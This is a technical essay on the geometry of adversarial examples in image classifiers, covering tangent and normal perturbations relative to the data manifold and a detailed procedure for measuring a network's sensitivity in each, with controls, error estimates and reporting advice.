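Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasize the codimension, D − d, which is the number of normal directions. A classifier that withstands every perturbation of length up to ε must be correct everywhere within ε of the manifold. This region is D-dimensional, but the training data lie on a d-dimensional manifold. A classifier can therefore label the whole manifold correctly and still misclassify points just off it, and the number of directions in which this can happen grows with the codimension.

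Their results show that a large codimension is not enough to cause errors. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, is robust if the training examples cover the manifold densely enough. The number needed depends on d, not on D. So errors can occur in the normal directions, but whether they do depends on the learning method.

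The dimpled manifold model of Shamir and colleagues is a possible explanation for why small worst-case perturbations can change a network's classification. In this model, the decision boundary moves close to the whole image manifold early in training and runs roughly parallel to it. Later, the boundary develops shallow dimples that put each training image on its correct side, so a short step normal to the manifold is enough to cross the boundary. Plots of the boundary in two- and three-dimensional examples show both phases. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated.

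The evidence from real images is weaker than the pictures suggest. If the boundary ran parallel to the manifold, its gradient would be almost perpendicular to the manifold and α would be well below d/D. In the table above, α was below d/D only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. The drop in distance during training would also occur if the network became more sensitive in every direction. The measurements do support the more modest claim that worst-case perturbations are mostly normal to the manifold, because most directions are normal and the network's gradient is not concentrated enough in tangent directions to change that.

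Searching only the tangent directions produced changes that made sense to a person, such as a plane taking on the shape and colour of a bird, while the normal perturbations looked like faint noise around the object.

### Worst cases on the manifold

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found worst cases that lie exactly on the manifold. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point is on. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet a search that never left the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

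They attribute this to concentration of measure, which means that most of the surface of a high-dimensional shape lies near any region of moderate size. On a sphere of radius 1, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√D for a classifier with error rate μ, wherever its errors lie. This is the noise formula with σ = 1/√D, since each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has that standard deviation. With D = 500 and an error rate of one in 10 million, the average distance is at most about 0.23.

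These spheres are 499-dimensional surfaces in a 500-dimensional space, so there is only one normal direction at each point. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, α would be 99.8% on average, and confining a perturbation to the sphere would lengthen it by about 0.1%. The result is therefore compatible with worst-case perturbations of photographs being mostly normal to the data manifold, because nearly all directions are normal there.

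Concentration on the manifold weakens as d falls, so it should be much weaker for photographs if their d is small. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors on the spheres when D was below 100. With d = 28, an error rate of 7% guarantees errors only within about 0.28 radii. If CIFAR-10 images lay on a sphere with random images 20 apart, its radius would be 14 and the guaranteed distance about 4. The tangent-only search on CIFAR-10 found errors at 1.9, closer than concentration requires.

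Other theories apply concentration to the full input space and assume that each class spreads smoothly over it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by shrinking the same photographs to a range of resolutions. As the resolution rose, the volume occupied by each class's images shrank exponentially, which breaks the assumption. Label-changing perturbations still became easier to find at higher resolutions for many kinds of network. The paper does not establish whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

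Stutz and colleagues treat worst cases on the manifold as ordinary generalization errors. They found that extra training data helps against these errors but barely helps against worst cases that are free to leave the manifold. This is good evidence that vulnerability in tangent directions and vulnerability in normal directions have different causes, at least in the small networks and simple images they studied.

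Many worst-case perturbations combine tangent and normal parts. After Bordt and colleagues trained their digit classifier on worst-case perturbations, α was about 46%. If the decision boundary were flat, a purely tangent perturbation would then have to be 1.47 times as long as the shortest unrestricted one to change the label, and a purely normal perturbation 1.36 times as long. A perturbation 1.2 times the minimum length could therefore change the label only by combining both parts, and testing tangent and normal perturbations of that length separately would find no vulnerability.

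### Class regions that fill the input space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from images of random pixels and change them until the network is confident. They measure how many dimensions the samples spread over using the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal axes. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network this is about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. They argue that each class region fills so much of the input space that every image is close to every class.

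One example is CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The images it matched to "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise to people and spread over more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. The same was true of the images it matched to a string of random letters.

The theory predicts that the class regions of more robust networks have lower dimension and lie farther from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 networks. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above that of real images, and only their lowest-dimensional classes produced recognizable pictures.

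Part of this correlation follows from the method. If a class region is close to every random image, the sampling barely changes its random starting pixels, which already spread evenly over all D dimensions, so a short distance automatically produces a high participation ratio. The participation ratio also describes the region's shape rather than its intrinsic dimension. Every set defined by a confidence above 90% has full dimension D in the strict sense, because a small enough change to any of its members keeps the confidence above the threshold.

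The theory also does not fully explain why worst-case perturbations are so small. In the paper's simplified model, where a class region is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 when the region has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but the CIFAR-10 network of Shamir and colleagues changed its answer after an average step of 0.3. The number of dimensions alone does not explain such a short distance. A network's output also has to change steeply in some directions near real images, and on CIFAR-10 about 97% of the squared gradient was normal to the estimated manifold.

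## Measuring tangent and normal sensitivity separately

The 97% figure for CIFAR-10 depends on an estimate of the tangent space. With such an estimate, one can split a network's response to random noise into tangent and normal parts using only forward passes. But the result depends heavily on the lengths chosen for the tangent and normal noise vectors, and errors in the estimated tangent space can change it several-fold.

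### The procedure

The procedure needs a tangent basis at each image, a set of d vectors that span the estimated tangent space. These bases usually come from local PCA, an autoencoder or a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise). Kohli, Robertson and colleagues call local PCA the standard approach in *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* (2025). Bordt and colleagues use the derivatives of an autoencoder's decoder, and *Landing with the Score* (2025) uses a diffusion model.

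1. Make the basis vectors perpendicular and of length 1 with a QR decomposition, a standard numerical routine, and use them as the columns of T. Decoder derivatives are generally neither perpendicular nor of equal length.
2. Draw a vector ε of D independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1.
3. Compute the tangent part TTᵀε and the normal part ε − TTᵀε. Multiplying by Tᵀ first avoids building a D × D matrix.
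4. Rescale each part to the chosen size.
5. For each rescaled part δ, run the network on x + δ and x − δ and record half the difference between the two outputs, which cancels the second-order term.
6. Square the recorded changes and average them over many draws and images.

If the perturbed pixels were clipped to the range from 0 to 1, a perturbation projected onto the tangent space would generally no longer be tangent.

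For small noise with variance σ² in each direction, the average squared changes from the tangent and normal noise should add up to the average squared change from the unprojected noise σε. If the sum differs from the unprojected value by more than the sampling error, σ is too large for a linear approximation.

If gradients are available, α can be computed without noise. For a single output, α is ‖Tᵀg‖²/‖g‖², which takes one backward pass. Noise is still necessary when the network is a black box, or when the question is about noise of a particular size.

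### Equal variance or equal length

Which response looks larger depends on step 4. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) change in the output for two ways of rescaling. It uses CIFAR-10, with D = 3,072 and d = 28, and a gradient of length 1 with 10% of its squared length along the manifold.

| Rescaling | Tangent noise: σ per direction | Length | Response | Normal noise: σ per direction | Length | Response |
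|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variance | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.032 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.095 |
| Equal length | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.032 | 0.0096 | 0.53 | 0.0091 |

The normal response is 3 times the tangent response when the two perturbations have equal variance, but the tangent response is about 3.5 times the normal one when they have equal length. The network is the same in both rows. The ranking reverses because equal length gives the normal noise much less energy than equal variance does, and spreads that energy over 3,044 directions.

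Perturbations with equal variance per direction measure how much of the response to isotropic noise comes from each set of directions, because the tangent and normal parts then have the sizes they have in isotropic noise. Tangent and normal perturbations of equal length show whether the network is more sensitive along an average tangent direction or an average normal one. For any α between d/D (0.91%) and 50%, the normal response is larger under equal variance and the tangent response is larger under equal length.

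Srinivas and colleagues use both unscaled and equal-length perturbations. Their definition of off-manifold robustness divides the squared response to the unscaled normal part of the noise by the squared response to the whole noise vector. They prove that this ratio tends to 1 − α as the noise shrinks. Their plots, however, compare tangent and normal perturbations of equal length, so a network whose two curves meet still has a ratio of about 0.96 under their definition.

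Kang and colleagues also compared isotropic noise with noise along the manifold at matched lengths, by multiplying the standard deviation of the isotropic noise by √(d/D). Jacobsen and colleagues did not rescale their tangent noise, so it is shorter than isotropic noise with the same σ.

When tangent and normal perturbations have equal length, the ratio of the tangent response to the normal response is √((D − d)/d) times the ratio under equal variance. Here that factor is 10.4.

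Shrinking the normal noise to match the length of the tangent noise is safer than stretching the tangent noise. A tangent perturbation as long as ordinary noise at σ = 0.1 would have length 5.5, with a standard deviation of about 1 in each tangent direction. On a circle of radius 2.5, roughly the radius of curvature for the shifted white square, a tangent step of that length would end 3.5 outside the circle. Most of the measured response would then come from leaving the manifold.

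### Tilted basis vectors

Suppose an estimated basis vector is not quite tangent, but tilted by an angle θ towards a normal direction. It equals cos θ · t + sin θ · n, where t is a tangent and n a normal unit vector. Ignoring the cross term, which averages to zero if the tilt is unrelated to the gradient, the squared gain along it is

measured squared gain = cos²θ · (squared gain along t) + sin²θ · (squared gain along n)

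If all 28 vectors tilt by θ towards unrelated normal directions, the measured share of the response becomes

α cos²θ + (1 − α) · d/(D − d) · sin²θ

If the true α is 10%, tilting the basis by 30 degrees gives a measured α of 7.7%, tilting it by 60 degrees gives 3.1%, and a completely wrong basis gives 0.8%. Random errors in the basis pull the measured α towards chance, so a value near d/D may only mean that the basis is poor.

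Non-random errors can instead raise α. A PCA basis tilts towards directions in which the neighbours differ, including any fixed offset between classes. Suppose α is 1% and half of the squared gradient norm lies along one such offset direction. Tilting one basis vector by 10 degrees towards that direction would raise the measured α to about 2.5%.

Large tilts are likely for photographs. On a circle of radius R, the line to a neighbour at distance s makes an angle of arcsin(s/2R) with the tangent. For a CIFAR-10 image with an unusually near neighbour at s = 5, this angle is about 14 degrees if R is 10. If R is 2.5, the neighbour is on the opposite side of the circle, and the line to it is normal to the circle. PCA also needs at least as many neighbours as there are tangent directions, so the closest few are not enough.

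Even with unlimited data, a neighbourhood can be too small. *Manifold Learning via Manifold Deflation* (2020) shows that when the data have off-manifold noise, the points in a small enough neighbourhood look like a uniform sample from a D-dimensional ball, which has no preferred directions. Kohli and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off, in which noise corrupts small neighbourhoods and curvature distorts large ones. The best size depends on the reach and the noise level, which are usually unknown.

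Kohli and colleagues therefore use the whole data set. They connect neighbouring points into a graph and compute functions that vary as slowly as possible over it. The data are thin in normal directions, so a function that changes much across them has to change fast. So the slow functions change mainly along the manifold, and their gradients at a point span the tangent space. In their experiments this method was much more robust to noise than local PCA, for example on a noisy wavy circle with 14 neighbours per point.

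When the true tangent space is known, one can measure the tilt of the estimated space directly. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) uses the sine of the largest angle between the two spaces to compare estimators on a noisy doughnut surface. For photographs, where the true space is unknown, a partial substitute is to estimate bases T₁ and T₂ from separate halves of the data and compute ‖T₁ᵀT₂‖²/d. This is 1 for identical spaces and about d/D for unrelated ones. If both bases tilt independently by θ, it is about cos⁴θ, so a value of 0.56 suggests a tilt of 30 degrees. This method does not detect errors that both halves share, such as those from curvature.

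### Too few or too many directions

The basis may also have the wrong number of vectors. If the true d is 100 and the basis has 28, the "normal" noise includes the other 72 tangent directions, which account for 72/3,044, or 2.4%, of its energy.

Leaving tangent directions out of the basis can inflate the measured normal response, because the network's response may be concentrated in those directions. If the true α is 90% and the tangent response is spread evenly over the 100 tangent directions, the 72 missing from the basis cause 87% of the response attributed to normal directions. The table shows the effect of a wrong basis size when α is 10%, assuming that all tangent directions share one gain and all normal directions share another.

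| True d | Basis size | True α | Measured α | True ratio of squared gains, r | Measured r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 10% | 2.8% | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 28 | 128 | 10% | 13% | 12.1 | 3.4 |

A tangent basis that is too small greatly lowers α but hardly affects r, the equal-length comparison. One that is too large greatly lowers r but hardly affects α, because the extra normal directions add little to the total tangent response but lower the average per direction.

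Common ways of choosing the basis size can make it too large or too small. With local PCA, the size depends on a variance threshold that the user chooses. An autoencoder's basis has as many vectors as its compressed code has numbers, whatever the data's dimension. *GeoEdit* (2026) applies PCA to images that a diffusion model generates from slightly different random inputs. It proves a bound on the tilt for bases with no more directions than the true d. This favours small bases, but a small basis makes α too low. Repeating the measurement with several basis sizes shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

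One can also separate tangent and normal noise without a sharp cut-off. Kim, Ye and Kim (2026) show in *MaDeL* that, for data on a flat subspace, the best linear network of limited size for removing noise of variance σ² keeps the directions in which the data vary most. It multiplies a direction with data variance λ by w = λ/(λ + σ²), which is also how much that direction adds to the denoising estimate of d. The best such network for predicting the noise keeps the directions with the least variance and multiplies them by 1 − w. The same weights can be used to split the test noise into a tangent part, with variance σ²w along each direction, and a normal part, with variance σ²(1 − w). The squared responses to the two parts still add up to the total.

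### A random subspace as a control

The simplest control is to replace T with d random perpendicular directions and repeat the whole measurement. To get them, fill a D × d matrix with Gaussian numbers and apply the QR decomposition. For CIFAR-10 with d = 28, the control should return

- a tangent share α of 0.91% on average, which is d/D,
- equal responses when the two kinds of noise have equal length,
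- a normal response about 10.4 times the "tangent" one when they have equal variance.

When each draw uses a fresh subspace, the equal-length result holds for any network and any noise size, not just in the linear range. Both kinds of noise then point in a uniformly random direction, as isotropic noise does. If the two responses still differ by more than the sampling error, the code has a mistake, such as a basis that is not perpendicular or an error in the rescaling.

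A control can also reveal errors in the expected baseline. Bordt and colleagues compare each gradient's length ratio with √(d/D). For their chest X-rays, the appendix lists d = 7,168 tangent directions, D = 57,344 pixels and a baseline of 0.20, but the baseline should be √(7,168/57,344) = 0.35. A ratio of 0.3 would be above the stated baseline but below the correct one.

Kang and colleagues included such a control when they trained a small recurrent network using random changes to its weights. For the control, they drew the changes from a fixed random subspace with the same dimension as the network's activity manifold, and scaled them to the same size as changes drawn from the manifold. The manifold changes worked better, so their advantage did not come only from having fewer dimensions.

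Comparing against a random subspace does not control for smoothness. Tangent directions tend to be smooth patterns, and a network may respond more to any smooth pattern than to speckle. Perturbing the image along the tangent basis of another randomly chosen image would test this. If the response is as large as with the image's own basis, the network is sensitive to natural-looking changes in general, not specifically to the changes possible at that image.

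### How many draws

For one output and small tangent noise, each recorded change is a Gaussian number with mean zero and variance σ²‖Pg‖². The square of such a number, divided by its mean, has variance 2. Averaging n independent squares therefore gives a relative error of

√(2/n)

The relative error of the mean squared response is 10% for 200 draws and 1% for 20,000. The relative error of the root-mean-square response is half as large. Neither error depends on D, as in other uses of random projections. *Randomized residual-based error estimators for parametrized equations* (2018) calculates that 17 random projections are enough to estimate the lengths of a billion vectors at once, each to within a factor of 10, with a failure probability of one in 10,000.

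Measuring the tangent part takes less compute if we step a short distance forwards and backwards along each of the 28 basis vectors. This takes 56 forward passes and gives ‖Pg‖² with no sampling error. The same method would take 6,088 passes for the normal part, so random noise is better there.

Measuring the tangent part directly is also much more accurate than subtracting the normal response from the total. If α is 2%, the normal response makes up 98% of the total squared response. If each is estimated from 10,000 independent draws, their difference has an error of about 2 percentage points, as large as α itself.

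With several outputs, the error is at most √(2/n) and falls as the response spreads over more of them. For networks with gradients, *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) describes a different method, which multiplies the Jacobian by a random unit vector on the output side. This takes one backward pass and gives a vector of D numbers. Its squared length, times the number of outputs, equals ‖J‖² on average, and projecting it onto T splits the estimate into tangent and normal parts. The error falls as 1/√n with n random vectors, and as 1/√(nm) when one also averages over m images. For ten classes, ten backward passes give the exact Jacobian, so the method is mainly useful for data sets with many classes, such as ImageNet with 1,000.

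For an average over a test set, many images with one draw each are better than a few images with many draws, because images differ from one another. But one draw per image yields only the ratio of the total responses, in which images with steep gradients count most. If one image has a squared gradient of 100 and an α of 2%, and another has a squared gradient of 1 and an α of 50%, the ratio of totals is 2.5%, while the average α is 26%. Estimating the average α requires an accurate α for each image.

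### Recovering the gradient itself

Measuring the size of the response is far easier than finding the direction that causes it. Dividing each change by σ gives gᵀu, where u is a D-dimensional standard Gaussian vector. The natural estimate of the gradient g is the average of (gᵀu)u over n draws, which is correct on average because E[uuᵀ] = I.

To find its error, rotate the axes so that g points along the first one. The average squared length of a single term is then

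‖g‖² · E[u₁²(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_D²)] = ‖g‖² · (3 + D − 1) = (D + 2)‖g‖²

since E[u₁⁴] = 3 and each of the other D − 1 products averages 1. Subtracting the squared length of the mean, ‖g‖², leaves a variance of (D + 1)‖g‖², so the relative squared error after n draws is (D + 1)/n. For CIFAR-10, 3,073 draws leave an error as long as the gradient itself, and reducing the squared error to 10% takes about 31,000.

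Noise confined to the tangent space has only d random components, so the same calculation gives a relative squared error of (d + 1)/n. With d = 28, 29 draws leave an error as long as the tangent gradient, and 290 draws reduce the squared error to 10% of the tangent gradient's squared length. The estimate converges to the tangent gradient Pg, not the whole gradient.

A better estimator does not remove the dependence on D, because each response gives one linear equation in D unknowns. After n draws, D − n directions are still undetermined. Solving the equations exactly after 307 draws would recover, on average, only 10% of the gradient's squared length.

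### What to state in a report

A reader needs the following to interpret or repeat the measurement:

- **The noise level.** Give σ per direction and the typical length of each kind of noise, along with the pixel scale.
- **The norm convention.** State whether the two kinds of noise have equal variance or equal length, and whether the shares refer to length or squared length. An α of 10% is 0.32 in the convention of Bordt and colleagues and 0.90 in the definition of Srinivas and colleagues, which gives the normal share.
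- **The dimension d of the basis**, together with D and the results for a smaller and a larger basis.
- **The source of the basis**, including the number of neighbours or the size of the autoencoder's code, and whether the basis belongs to the image itself or to its reconstruction.
- **The outputs.** Srinivas and colleagues measure changes in the probabilities but take gradients of the logits. With squared changes in the probabilities, one image at 50% confidence can count as much as about 800 images at 99% confidence with equally steep logits.
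- **The control.** Report the result for a random subspace of the same dimension on the same images, and the number of draws behind both results.
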